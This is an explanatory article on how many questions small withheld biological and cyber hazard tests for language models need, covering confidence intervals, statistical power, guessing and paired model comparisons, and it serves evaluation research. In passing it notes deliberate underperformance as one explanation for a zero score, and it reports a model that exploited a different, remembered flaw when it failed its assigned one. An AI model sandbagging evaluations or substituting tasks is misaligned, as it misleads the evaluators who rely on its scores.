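# How many questions a small withheld hazard test needs: statistical power, exposure and reuse

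## What a withheld hazard set is and what its score decides

AI developers and outside evaluators test language models for knowledge that could help someone build a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon, or mount a serious cyberattack. The cheapest such test is a list of questions with known answers. A hazard question is one whose correct answer shows knowledge or skill that could help someone cause mass harm. A model's score is the share of these questions it answers correctly. Some lists are public, while a withheld set, also called a private holdout, is a list that its owners keep secret from model developers and the public.

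The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP) has a part of each kind. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) published 3,668 four-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security in *The WMDP Benchmark*, which cost more than $200,000 to develop. (The Center for AI Safety's web announcement, also titled *The WMDP Benchmark*, gives 4,157, apparently the count at first release.) The public questions cover precursors, neighbours and components of dangerous knowledge, but not the dangerous knowledge itself. To keep that knowledge out, the team asked domain experts to flag sensitive questions and immediately dropped every flagged one. Two more experts then checked each biology and chemistry question.

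The screening removed 122 biosecurity questions, about a tenth as many as the 1,273 that stayed public, and the team kept them as a private test. They needed it to check their paper's proposed method of unlearning, which means altering a trained model so that it loses one body of knowledge and keeps the rest. The method cut the accuracy of Zephyr-7B, a small open model, on the public biosecurity questions from 63.7% to 31.2%, where random guessing would score 25%. But the public questions are only proxies for dangerous knowledge, and a model might lose what they cover while keeping related dangerous material. So Li and colleagues tested the model on the 122 private questions before and after unlearning. Both times its accuracy was close to its accuracy on the public set, and they concluded that the unlearning had extended to the withheld material.

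Evaluators withhold hazard questions for two reasons. The first, which applies to any exam, is that a public question can end up in the text developers collect for training, and a model that has memorised the answer scores higher than its knowledge of the subject warrants. The second is that a good hazard question points to a step that a weapon-maker would find hard, so a full list of such questions with their answers would help such a person. That would be true even if no model ever trained on the questions, so an evaluator can't simply publish a set that is no longer useful for testing.

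SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, describes secrecy as a trade-off in its essay *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*. The closer a test comes to a specific threat, the stronger the case for keeping it fully private, but the less outsiders can check it. Sharing the set with third-party auditors helps a little. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed the published tests of eight developers. They found that developers also left out details with no obvious danger in them, such as the range of possible scores on a test, and that readers had to take most of the non-public results on trust.

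### Sets now in use

The best-known hazard set in biology is SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). Each question describes a laboratory problem, sometimes with an image, and lists four to ten statements. A model earns credit only if it picks every true statement and no false one. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* reports that 57 expert virologists helped develop the test. SecureBio's review of its work in 2025 lists three other tests as non-public: World Class Bio, the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test and the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test. When SecureBio assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it gave a question count only for World Class Bio among these three.

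Developers hold their own sets and describe them in system cards, the safety reports they publish alongside new models. The counts below come from the evaluators' papers and from two system cards of September 2026: OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* and Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

| Set | Questions | Who holds it | Who has seen it | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
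| Excluded WMDP biosecurity questions | 122 | The WMDP team | The team and its expert reviewers | Li and colleagues |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 322 | SecureBio | Virologists who helped develop it, expert test-takers, OpenAI, Anthropic | OpenAI, AI Frontiers |
| World Class Bio | 96 | SecureBio | SecureBio and the specialists who sat parts of it | SecureBio |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 | OpenAI | OpenAI, its partner Gryphon Scientific, experts who set the baseline | OpenAI |
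| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | OpenAI | Scientists who wrote and reviewed it, 12 expert test-takers | OpenAI |
| DNA Synthesis Screening Evasion | 10 target pathogens | SecureBio | SecureBio, Anthropic | Anthropic |

Each of these sets has fewer than 350 questions. Few are strictly withheld, because OpenAI owns two of the sets it uses to judge its own models, and OpenAI and Anthropic both run the VCT themselves.

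### Three decisions

Evaluators use a score from a withheld hazard set to decide whether a model is below a danger threshold, whether a new version is more capable than the last, or whether leakage has inflated a public benchmark score.

Thresholds usually come from human experts. OpenAI runs four question sets to judge whether a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. Its threshold on the VCT is 31%, the estimated score of an 80th-percentile virologist, based on a group of 36. GPT-6 Astra scored 55.78%. Anthropic uses the experts' average of 22.1% as its threshold on the same test, so a score of 25% would count as notable at Anthropic but fall below OpenAI's threshold.

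Whether Astra exceeded the 80% threshold on OpenAI's 60-question tacit knowledge set depended on how the company counted refusals. Astra scored 63.33%, but it had declined to answer many of the questions. When OpenAI counted each refusal as a success (a model may be able to answer questions it refuses), the score rose to 90%, a difference of 16 questions. Astra ended above the threshold on three of the four sets, and OpenAI treats it as having High capability in biology and chemistry, which brings stronger safeguards.

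A score below the threshold is more informative than a score above it. Li and colleagues make this point about WMDP. A model that scores badly probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with an attack, but a model that scores well may still be unable to combine what it knows. A threshold test is therefore mostly useful for reassurance, so the main error to worry about is a wrongly low score.

Comparing model versions is difficult even when both take the same test, because the differences in score are small. Anthropic recently updated its implementation of the VCT. Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.59 and Claude Opus 5 scored 0.55 under the new implementation; under the old one, Mythos 5 had 0.56 and Opus 5 had 0.59, so the two models changed places. Anthropic does not regard the shifts as meaningful differences in capability, which seems right, but then a gap of three or four points on this test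 can't rank two models by itself. On World Class Bio, SecureBio measured GPT-6 Astra at 61.6% and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at 67.6%, a difference of about six answers on 96 questions.

The comparison can affect how thoroughly a new model is tested. Anthropic may skip its most laborious studies for a model that doesn't push the frontier, including uplift trials, which measure how much better people perform a task with the model's help. If a real gain goes unnoticed at this stage, the new version could miss those studies.

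The third matter is leakage, which occurs when exposed questions or answers enter a model's training and change its score. If a model does much better on public questions than on withheld ones of the same kind and difficulty, memorised answers are a likely explanation, and SecureBio still counts private holdouts among the important ways to detect them. In cybersecurity, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test built on 41 known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine, but OpenAI suspects that exposure to historical flaws inflated the result. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and exploited that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second version from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did far better on this version than GPT-5.6 Sol, so memory alone can't explain the improvement.

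### Chance, and the words for it

All three decisions rest on a sample. Evaluators use the 96 questions in World Class Bio to judge how well a model knows the subject as a whole. The usual approach is to treat the set as a random draw from a question population, an imagined and much larger pool of similar questions. The true score is the share of that pool that a model would answer correctly. Nobody can observe it, so evaluators use the score on the set as an estimate.

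Coin tosses show how far such an estimate can be from the true rate. A fair coin has a true rate of 50% heads, but 100 tosses give exactly 50 heads only about one time in twelve. The typical distance between the observed rate and the true rate is the standard error. For a true rate $p$ and $n$ independent tosses, it equals $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For a fair coin, that is 10 percentage points at 25 tosses and 5 points at 100, because halving the error takes four times as many tosses.

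Someone who doesn't know the true rate can report a confidence interval, a range computed so that over many repetitions it contains the true rate at a stated frequency, usually 95%. A rough version extends two standard errors to each side. After 54 heads in 100 tosses it runs from about 44% to 64%. (The rough version misbehaves in small sets and near 0% or 100%, and better methods exist.)

Now suppose that the coin may be loaded to land heads 60% of the time, and that an inspector calls it loaded if 100 tosses give 59 heads or more. A fair coin reaches 59 by luck about 4% of the time, which is a false alarm. A loaded coin falls short of 59 about 38% of the time, which is a miss. The remaining 62% is the test's statistical power, the probability that it detects a difference of a given size when the difference exists. With only 25 tosses, and a cutoff of 17 heads that keeps false alarms near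 5%, the power drops to 27%. Finding "no sign of loading" after 25 tosses is therefore very little evidence that the coin is fair.

Each question in a hazard set corresponds to one toss. If Zephyr-7B's true score on questions like the 122 excluded ones was about 64%, the standard error was a little over 4 points. That was precise enough for Li and colleagues' purpose, because unlearning had moved the public score by more than 32 points. But 122 questions were too few to show whether the private and public scores agreed to within 2 or 3 points.

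Published error figures don't all measure the same kind of chance variation. SecureBio reports GPT-5.5's score on the VCT as 52.0% ± 0.3%, averaged over at least ten runs. Treating the test's 322 questions as independent gives a standard error of up to 2.8 points, about nine times the published figure. The 0.3 makes sense only as a measure of how much the score varies when the same model answers the same questions again. The score also depends on which 322 questions the virologists happened to write, and repeat runs don't reduce that uncertainty.

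### Why a miss and a false alarm cost different things

An inspector can reduce both misses and false alarms by tossing the coin more times. If the number of tosses is fixed, lowering one error rate raises the other. For example, lowering the cutoff from 59 heads to 56 cuts misses from 38% to 18% but raises false alarms from 4% to 14%.

Where to set the cutoff depends on how much harm each error does. In a threshold test, a false alarm puts safeguards on a model that didn't need them, so biologists and security researchers meet refusals in legitimate work, and the developer loses time and customers. That harm is real, but a developer who finds the mistake can lift the restriction. A miss means that a model able to help with a mass-casualty weapon goes out with weaker protections, and if the developer has published the model's weights, nobody can recall it. SecureBio calls the asymmetry catastrophic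 and considers an erroneous all-clear far worse than a false positive. Hazard testing is therefore poorly served by the common practice in other fields of holding false alarms to 5% and accepting whatever power is left.

When checking for leakage, the worse mistake is a false alarm, in which an evaluator attributes a high score to memorised answers when the capability is real. An evaluator who misses leakage that inflated a public score will think the model more dangerous than it is, which mostly leads to unnecessary caution.

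### What reporting rules require

*STREAM (ChemBio)*, by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), has the most specific guidance on reporting. It is a voluntary standard for how developers write up chemical and biological benchmark tests, and was drawn up in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Under its checklist, a model report should state the number of questions, the number of runs, measures of uncertainty, and what result, if any, would rule a dangerous capability in or out. If a detail is too sensitive to publish, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer show it to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and publish a statement from that body.

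The checklist has no item on statistical power. The standard covers only the quality of reporting, so a developer who writes "60 questions" meets the item on question counts, whether or not 60 are enough for the decision.

Official guidance is more general. McCaslin and colleagues describe dangerous-capability tests as a key component of the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, one of the regimes that Anthropic wrote its compliance framework to meet. Developers who sign the code commit to rigorous, state-of-the-art model evaluations, but the code sets no minimum number of questions. In the United States, the AI Risk Management Framework (2023) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also voluntary, calls for performance assessments with measures of uncertainty but does not specify a sample size or a required level of power.

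Model reports in 2025 fell well short even of the reporting standard. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three developers' reports with STREAM's criteria. OpenAI's report on o3 met, fully or in part, 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to one troubleshooting test and 8 of the 22 for a set of long-form biorisk questions. The best-documented test in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 reached 11 of 23, and the best in Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 5 of 19.

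## The margin of error on a single score

The margin of error is wide on sets this small. For example, GPT-6 Astra scored 61.6% on the 96 questions of World Class Bio, which is compatible with a true score anywhere from about 52% to 71%. Evaluators calculate such ranges from the standard error, but the textbook method becomes unreliable on small sets.

### The standard error and the usual interval

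Suppose a right answer counts as 1, a wrong answer counts as 0, and a model's true score is $p$. Its result on one randomly drawn question has mean $p$ and variance $p(1-p)$, where variance is the average squared distance from the mean. The variances of independent questions add up, so the number of right answers out of $n$ has variance $np(1-p)$. The score is that number divided by $n$, so its variance is $np(1-p)/n^2 = p(1-p)/n$. The square root of this is the standard error used for the coin tosses above.

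Nobody knows $p$, so evaluators put the observed score $\hat p$ in its place. They then rely on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent draws roughly follows a normal curve. About 95% of a normal curve lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre, so the usual 95% interval is

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

Statisticians call it the Wald interval or the normal interval. If a model answers all 20 questions in a set correctly, $\hat p(1-\hat p)$ is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty. The same happens at 0%. With 19 right out of 20, the interval runs from 85% to 105%.

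Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, computed intervals for real models on a 20-question test of tool use and a 15-problem mathematics competition. On both tests, some intervals had zero width and others extended beyond the range of possible scores.

The luck that affects a score also affects its estimated standard error. If a strong model scores close to 100% by luck, its interval will also be very narrow, so the interval can be narrowest when the score is misleading.

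### Three better intervals

The Wilson interval avoids these faults by not putting $\hat p$ into the standard error. It keeps every candidate value of $p$ for which the observed score would be unsurprising, using the standard error that belongs to that candidate:

$$|\hat p - p| \le z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}, \quad z = 1.96$$

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in $p$, and its two solutions are the ends of the interval:

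$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}} \pm \frac{z}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}$$

Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, explains the centre of the Wilson interval as a weighted average of the observed score and one half, as though someone had added about four imaginary questions, two answered correctly and two not. For a score of 88% on 30 cases, Anglin gets 76% to nearly 100% from the normal formula and 72% to 96% from Wilson's. Wilson's interval also keeps a sensible width when the score is near 0% or 100%. *Not the Same Protector* (2026), a study of how chatbots intervene to protect users, uses it for that reason, and a behaviour that never occurred in 30 trials gets a range of 0% to 11.4%.

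The Clopper-Pearson interval does without the normal curve altogether and uses exact binomial probabilities. Suppose a model gets $k$ questions right. The lower end is the value of $p$ at which $k$ or more right answers would have a probability of only 2.5%, and the upper end is the value at which $k$ or fewer would. Written with $B(q; a, b)$ for the point below which a share $q$ of a beta distribution lies, the ends are

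$$B(0.025;\ k,\ n-k+1) \quad\text{and}\quad B(0.975;\ k+1,\ n-k)$$

When $k$ is 0, the lower end is 0%, and when $k$ is $n$, the upper end is 100%. This interval contains the true score at least 95% of the time, whatever the true score is. Because of this guarantee, it is usually wider than it needs to be.

A Bayesian evaluator starts from a prior, which describes belief about the true score before the test. If the prior treats every score from 0% to 100% as equally likely, then after $k$ right answers out of $n$ the updated belief is a beta distribution with parameters $1+k$ and $1+n-k$. The middle 95% of that distribution is the interval. Given the prior, there is a 95% probability that the true score lies inside it, which is how many people wrongly read an ordinary confidence interval. The two kinds of interval are numerically close. For 10 right out of 20, the beta and Wilson intervals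 agree to within a fraction of a percentage point.

| Questions | Wilson, score of 50% | Clopper-Pearson, score of 50% | Wilson, score of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 29.9–70.1% | 27.2–72.8% | 69.9–97.2% |
| 50 | 36.6–63.4% | 35.5–64.5% | 78.6–95.7% |
| 100 | 40.4–59.6% | 39.8–60.2% | 82.6–94.5% |
| 200 | 43.1–56.9% | 42.9–57.1% | 85.1–93.4% |
| 400 | 45.1–54.9% | 45.0–55.0% | 86.7–92.6% |

A model that scores 50% on 20 questions could therefore know less than a third of the subject or more than two thirds. Even with 400 questions, more than in any of the withheld sets described above, the margin of error is about 5 points either way.

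OpenAI's 60-question tacit knowledge set shows how the margin of error can affect a decision. Astra scored 63%, with a Wilson interval of 50.7% to 74.4%, which is entirely below the 80% threshold. If refusals count as successes, its score rises to 90%, but the interval of 79.9% to 95.3% just includes the threshold, so the score isn't clearly above it.

### How often each interval contains the truth

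An interval method works if its coverage, the share of repetitions in which the interval contains the true score, matches the nominal 95%. Measuring coverage requires simulated data, because the true score is unknown in real data.

Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 true scores at random, with every value from 0% to 100% equally likely. For each score, they generated 200 artificial sets of results at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), making 80,000 sets in all. They repeated the simulation five times, and the coverage figures barely changed.

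At 100 questions, the nominal 95% normal interval covered the true score only 92.5% of the time, so it missed 7.5% of the time instead of 5%. Both it and the bootstrap, a popular method that builds an interval by repeatedly resampling the observed answers, did worse on smaller sets. The Wilson and Beta intervals stayed close to their nominal coverage even on very small sets, while Clopper-Pearson intervals were wider than necessary.

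*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) reports coverage for each sample size. The simulated half of the study used twelve true scores between 2% and 98%, seven of them within 10 points of 0% or 100%. The other half drew small samples from large sets of real benchmark results and treated the score on the full benchmark as the true score.

| Interval (nominal 95%) | 15 questions | 30 | 50 | 80 | 100 |
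|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, simulated | 69.1% | 80.3% | 87.5% | 90.1% | 91.3% |
| Wilson, simulated | 95.6% | 95.9% | 95.2% | 96.0% | 94.6% |
| Normal, real results | 84.9% | 90.7% | 92.9% | 94.0% | 94.9% |
| Wilson, real results | 96.1% | 95.6% | 95.8% | 96.1% | 96.2% |

The normal interval does badly in the simulations mainly because of the extreme true scores. A model with a true score of 2% gets all 15 questions wrong about 74% of the time, and the normal interval then shrinks to a single point at zero, which excludes the true score. In Arawjo's worst combination of true score and set size, the normal interval's coverage was 16.6%, while the Wilson interval's lowest coverage was 90.8%. On real results with 100 questions, the normal interval was nearly adequate. An evaluator with 100 questions and a score near 50% can therefore use it with little harm, but one with 30 questions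 and a score near zero, which is what a developer hopes to see on a hazard test, can be badly misled.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Beta interval for a single model's score. For harder cases, such as comparing models or handling groups of related questions, they prefer Bayesian methods. They decline to name a set size above which the normal interval becomes safe, since the better intervals are just as easy to compute and do no worse on large sets. Arawjo also chooses the Wilson interval and warns strongly against the bootstrap below 100 questions. Arawjo's software does not report any statistics below 15 questions.

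A more informative prior can get more out of few questions if the evaluator accepts a coarser answer. Xiao, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence in Large Language Model Evaluation*, ran six OpenAI models ten times on each of 50 questions. They then placed new models in the ranking by which questions each got right, not just how many. With 20 questions, the most probable place in the ranking still had a probability of at least 65%, but with 10 this fell below 50%. The method is hard to apply to a withheld hazard set because the evaluator would first have to run the secret questions on all the reference models, and a threshold taken from human experts isn't a place in a ranking of models.

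### How many questions a threshold decision needs

Suppose an evaluator wants to show that a model's true score is below 50%. Wrongly clearing the model is the worse mistake, so it makes sense to start by assuming that its true score is 50% and require strong evidence that it is lower. The 5% error rate then limits the chance of clearing a model whose true score is 50%, and power is the chance of clearing a model whose true score is lower.

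If the evaluator instead presumed the model safe and looked for proof that its true score was above 50%, they would need to see at least 15 right answers out of 20 to call it unsafe. A model with a true score of 60% would get fewer than that, and so pass as safe, 87% of the time.

Call the threshold $p_0$. The evaluator clears a model if its score is at or below a cutoff

$$c = p_0 - 1.645\sqrt{\frac{p_0(1-p_0)}{n}}$$

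where 1.645 replaces 1.96 because all of the 5% now sits on one side. (This is the Wilson inequality again, applied in one direction.) A model with a lower true score $p_1$ gets under the cutoff 80% of the time if $c$ lies 0.842 of that model's own standard errors above $p_1$:

$$c = p_1 + 0.842\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n}}$$

Setting the two expressions equal and solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_0-p_1}\right)^2$$

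Distinguishing a model's score from a 50% threshold takes about 67 questions if its true score is 35%, about 153 if it is 40%, and about 616 if it is 45%. Halving the distance to the threshold roughly quadruples the number of questions, because the formula divides by the square of the distance.

The cutoff itself is stricter than it may sound. On 67 questions a model has to get 26 or fewer right, a score of 39%, before the evaluator can declare it below 50%. A model that scores 45% on that set hasn't been shown to be below the threshold. (Counts come in whole numbers, so the real error rates differ slightly from the planned ones: a cutoff of 26 gives about 4% wrong all-clears and 78% power.)

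The same formula gives the true score a model needs for an 80% chance of being cleared on the existing sets. The model needs about 25% or less against OpenAI's 31% threshold on the Virology Capabilities Test, and about 66% or less against the 80% threshold on the tacit knowledge set. A model whose true score falls between one of these limits and the corresponding threshold can be safe by the developer's own definition and still not be cleared.

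*AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026), a medical benchmark, stated its threshold rule before any model had run. It tested models on 142 questions about Australian clinical rules, 112 of them withheld. A high score is the good outcome here, but the arithmetic is the same as for a hazard test. Models pass if the leading model's whole Wilson interval lies above the threshold and fail if it lies below. If the interval crosses the threshold, the result is inconclusive and the rule calls for more questions.

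GPT-6 Astra Pro answered 127 of 137 scored questions correctly, or 92.7%, with a confidence interval of 87.1% to 96.0%. Epstein originally set the pass threshold at 90% and raised it to 95% after seeing results from an earlier version. The interval includes both thresholds, so the result was inconclusive at either one. To pass at 95%, with the whole interval above the threshold, the model would have needed at least 136 correct answers.

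Epstein estimates that about 350 questions would put the whole interval below 95% if the model kept scoring 92.7%. But a model whose true score is 92.7% will score above that about half the time, so 350 questions give only about an even chance of that result. Reaching 80% power takes about 790 questions by the formula above, with 1.96 in place of 1.645 to match Epstein's two-sided interval.

Adding questions until the interval clears the line also has a drawback, which Epstein acknowledges. Each check of the score is another chance for luck to produce a verdict, so the real error rate rises above the stated one unless the evaluator sets a maximum number of questions in advance.

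### What guessing does to the range

On a four-choice test, a model that knows nothing scores about 25%, so only the range from 25% to 100% carries information about knowledge. If the model knows a share $s$ of the answers and guesses blindly at the rest, its expected score is

$$p = g + (1-g)s$$

where $g$ is the chance of a lucky guess. Solving for $s$ gives the chance-adjusted score, $(p-g)/(1-g)$. Before unlearning, Zephyr-7B's 63.7% on the public WMDP biosecurity questions corresponds to knowing about 52% of the answers. Its 31.2% afterwards corresponds to about 8%.

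Adjusting a score for guessing also widens its margin of error, by a third when each question has four choices. Suppose the evaluator wants to show that a model knows less than half the answers, and it really knows 40%. With open questions, the test needs about 153 questions, as before. With four choices, the threshold becomes a raw score of 62.5% and the model's true raw score becomes 55%. This narrows the gap from 10 points to 7.5, so the test needs about 262 questions. With true-or-false questions, it needs about 482.

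When scores are close to chance, a small test can't distinguish a little knowledge from none. On a set of 122 four-choice questions, the size of the withheld WMDP set, 38 right answers give a score of 31%. The 95% Wilson interval is 23.6% to 39.8%, which includes the 25% expected from guessing.

Random guessing succeeds less often in other formats. Each question on the Virology Capabilities Test has at least four statements to judge, so someone marking them at random would get the question right at most one time in 16. Epstein's benchmark mixes formats, so each question's score is adjusted for its own chance of a correct guess, and the results are averaged. The adjustment made little difference at the top, where GPT-6 Astra fell from 92.0% to 91.2%, and more at the bottom, where Llama 4 Maverick fell from 51.5% to 45.6%.

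All these adjustments assume that a model picks at random when it doesn't know the answer. But models can often rule out one or two options, which raises their chance of guessing correctly, or fall for a tempting wrong option, which lowers it. The adjusted score is therefore a rough guide to knowledge.

### A score of zero

A model with a true score of $p$ gets all $n$ questions wrong with probability $(1-p)^n$. The exact upper limit after a score of zero is the value of $p$ at which that probability falls to 5%:

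$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If a model answers every question wrong, the one-sided 95% upper limit on its true accuracy is 13.9% with 20 questions, 5.8% with 50, 3.0% with 100 and 1.5% with 200. Dividing 3 by the number of questions approximates this limit. The two-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson interval is a little more cautious because it allows only a 2.5% chance of error on each side, so its upper end is 16.8% with 20 questions and 7.1% with 50. The one-sided limit suits an evaluator who only wants to know how capable the model could still be.

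A model that fails all 20 questions may still be able to answer one in eight questions in the wider population. Whether that is reassuring depends on the threshold. A score of zero comfortably rules out a true score of 31%, but it is little evidence of whether the model knows any dangerous material.

A model guessing blindly at 20 four-choice questions gets every one wrong only about 0.3% of the time, so a score of zero on a multiple-choice test points to refusals, a fault in reading the answers, or deliberate underperformance rather than a lack of knowledge. The evaluator should look into those explanations before calculating any confidence limit.

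### What a clean result can prove

An upper limit shows which true scores remain plausible, but not how far evaluators should change their minds. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, addresses the second question for red-teaming, in which testers send a model prompts meant to draw out harmful output. Kaur studies the rate of harmful output per prompt rather than the model's knowledge, and a clean result means that no prompt succeeded.

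Kaur compares two hypotheses: that the harm rate is some worrying value $p$, and that it is an acceptable $p/2$. Someone who holds a certain odds between them should multiply those odds, after $n$ clean prompts, by the likelihood ratio

$$\Lambda = \left(\frac{1-p}{1-p/2}\right)^n$$

The likelihood ratio $\Lambda$ is the probability of a clean result under the worrying hypothesis divided by its probability under the acceptable one. A ratio of 0.5 halves the odds that the model is dangerous. Kaur defines the evidential ceiling of a test as the largest factor by which a single result can move the odds within a fixed testing budget. For a fixed list of prompts, a clean result is the strongest possible evidence for a verdict of "safe", so the ceiling for that verdict is $\Lambda$ at the largest $n$ the budget allows.

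At a harm rate of 1%, each clean prompt lowers the odds by only about half a percent, so the evidence builds slowly. Kaur works out how many prompts each claim needs:

| Claim after a clean result | Rate of 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of danger fall by half | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| A model at this rate passes less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
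| Odds fall tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Odds fall a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The row that applies depends on the stakes. If releasing a dangerous model would do a hundred times as much harm as an unnecessary delay, and the odds that the model is dangerous are even before testing, Kaur's rule requires the hundredfold fall in those odds.

The count in each row eventually exceeds any realistic budget, which Kaur caps at 100,000 independent prompts. With that cap, even the weakest of these shifts, halving the odds, is impossible for harm rates below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur argues that for rarer harms, developers should stop asking for bigger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

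Kaur does give weight to clean results. On a 520-prompt benchmark with a worrying rate of 1%, a clean result provides 1.4 times as many bits of evidence as one observed failure, because harm at that rate should have shown up about five times. At a rate of 0.1%, a single failure is stronger evidence than a clean result.

The mathematics is elementary, as Kaur admits, and the harm rates are assumptions. The calculation also treats prompts as independent, so a list full of variations on a few templates provides less evidence than an equally long list of unrelated prompts.

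The formula for a clean result also applies to knowledge questions, with "correct answer" in place of "harmful output", but the boundary for rare harms mostly does not. A harm rate of 1 in 10,000 matters because a released model answers millions of prompts, whereas developers set their knowledge thresholds at 20%, 30% or 80%. At those levels, each question is far more informative than one of Kaur's prompts. If the danger lies in a few critical facts, the evaluator can ask about them directly instead of relying on a random draw to include them.

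The likelihood ratio is useful for any score, not just zero. For the 67-question test, the two hypotheses are true scores of 50% and 35%. A model that gets 26 right just passes, but that score lowers the odds that its true score is 50% by a factor of only about 4.4. Someone who began with even odds should still give 50% a probability of about 18%, because the test's 5% error rate is not the probability that a model that passed is really at 50%. With 23 right answers, close to what a true 35% would produce, the odds fall by a factor of about 28.

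Another of Kaur's requirements applies equally to knowledge tests. A low score is evidence of safety only if a dangerous model would have scored high on the same questions, and Kaur recommends checking this on a reference model known to have the capability. If the reference model also fails, perhaps because the questions are badly worded or it refuses to answer them, the tested model's low score is not evidence of safety.

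An evaluator can use the same reasoning to get more from a small set. Kaur gives the example of a procedure that succeeds 90% of the time against a dangerous model and 10% of the time against an acceptable one. If the procedure fails once, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. At a harm rate of 0.1%, a fixed list would need roughly 4,400 clean prompts to do the same. An evaluator with room for only 50 questions therefore gains most by choosing ones that capable models nearly always get right and weaker models nearly always get wrong.

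## Detecting a change between two model versions

The difference between two versions' scores can be less certain than either score. On World Class Bio, GPT-6 Astra scored six points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If each model had answered its own set of 96 questions, the standard error of that difference would be 6.9 points, so two equally knowledgeable models would often score six points apart. But SecureBio gave both models the same questions, and comparing the results question by question, in a paired comparison, removes some of the noise.

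### Why the same questions help

Testing two models on the same questions, known as pairing, prevents differences in exam difficulty from affecting the comparison. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of one model that scores 50% on this year's exam and another that scores 60% on last year's. The second model may be better, or last year's exam may have been easier. Even with pairing, luck still affects the result in two ways. Some questions happen to suit one model more than the other, and a model may answer the same question differently when asked again.

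Without pairing, the standard error of the difference between models A and B is

$$SE_{\text{unpaired}} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2}$$

With pairing, it is

$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2r\,SE_A\,SE_B}$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the two models' scores across the questions. It is 1 if they succeed and fail on exactly the same questions, and 0 if one model's result on a question says nothing about the other's. When the two standard errors are equal, pairing multiplies the unpaired error by $\sqrt{1-r}$.

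Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between frontier models on popular tests, which would cut the standard error by 16% to 45%. With one answer per question, a difference between Astra and Sol would have to reach 11.3 points to be significant if their correlation were 0.3, or 7.4 points if it were 0.7, so the six-point drop would not be significant in either case.

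Calculating $r$ requires the question-by-question results. For readers who have only the two totals, Wang gives a rule of thumb based on more than 100,000 pairs of models. On many tests, the paired standard error of a difference is about the same as the standard error of one model's own score, so for Astra and Sol the paired standard error would be about 5 points. The rule fails on multiple-choice tests when models score near chance, where the paired standard error is closer to the larger unpaired one.

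Pairing also requires both versions to take the test under the same conditions. After a change like Anthropic's new implementation of the Virology Capabilities Test, the evaluator has to run the old version again. (A comparison of public with withheld questions can't use this kind of pairing at all, because the questions differ.)

### Miller's sample-size formula

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the number of questions a paired comparison needs:

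$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2\left(\omega^2 + \sigma_A^2/K_A + \sigma_B^2/K_B\right)}{\delta^2}$$

Here $\delta$ is the minimum detectable difference, the smallest true difference that the test detects with the chosen power. The two $z$ values set the error rates. For a two-sided false-alarm rate of 5%, the observed difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors. For 80% power, meaning that the observed difference exceeds this cutoff four times in five, the true difference must be 0.84 standard errors above the cutoff. The minimum detectable difference is therefore 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors.

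The term $\omega^2$ measures how much the difference between the two versions varies from question to question. It is the variance of the differences between their long-run success rates, meaning the rates each version would show if it answered each question thousands of times. If the new version improved by 5 points on every question, $\omega^2$ would be zero, and any sample of questions would show the same improvement. If it improved a lot on some questions and got worse on others, the result would depend heavily on which questions the set contained.

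The terms $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ measure the randomness in each version's answers. This randomness is greatest when a version has a 50% success rate on a question, and zero when it always answers correctly. The evaluator collects $K_A$ answers per question from version A and $K_B$ from version B, and averaging $K$ answers divides this part of the variance by $K$.

In a first example, Miller sets the answer randomness to zero and $\omega^2$ to 1/9. Detecting a 3-point difference then takes 969 questions, about ten times as many as World Class Bio has. Miller concludes that new tests should contain at least 1,000 questions.

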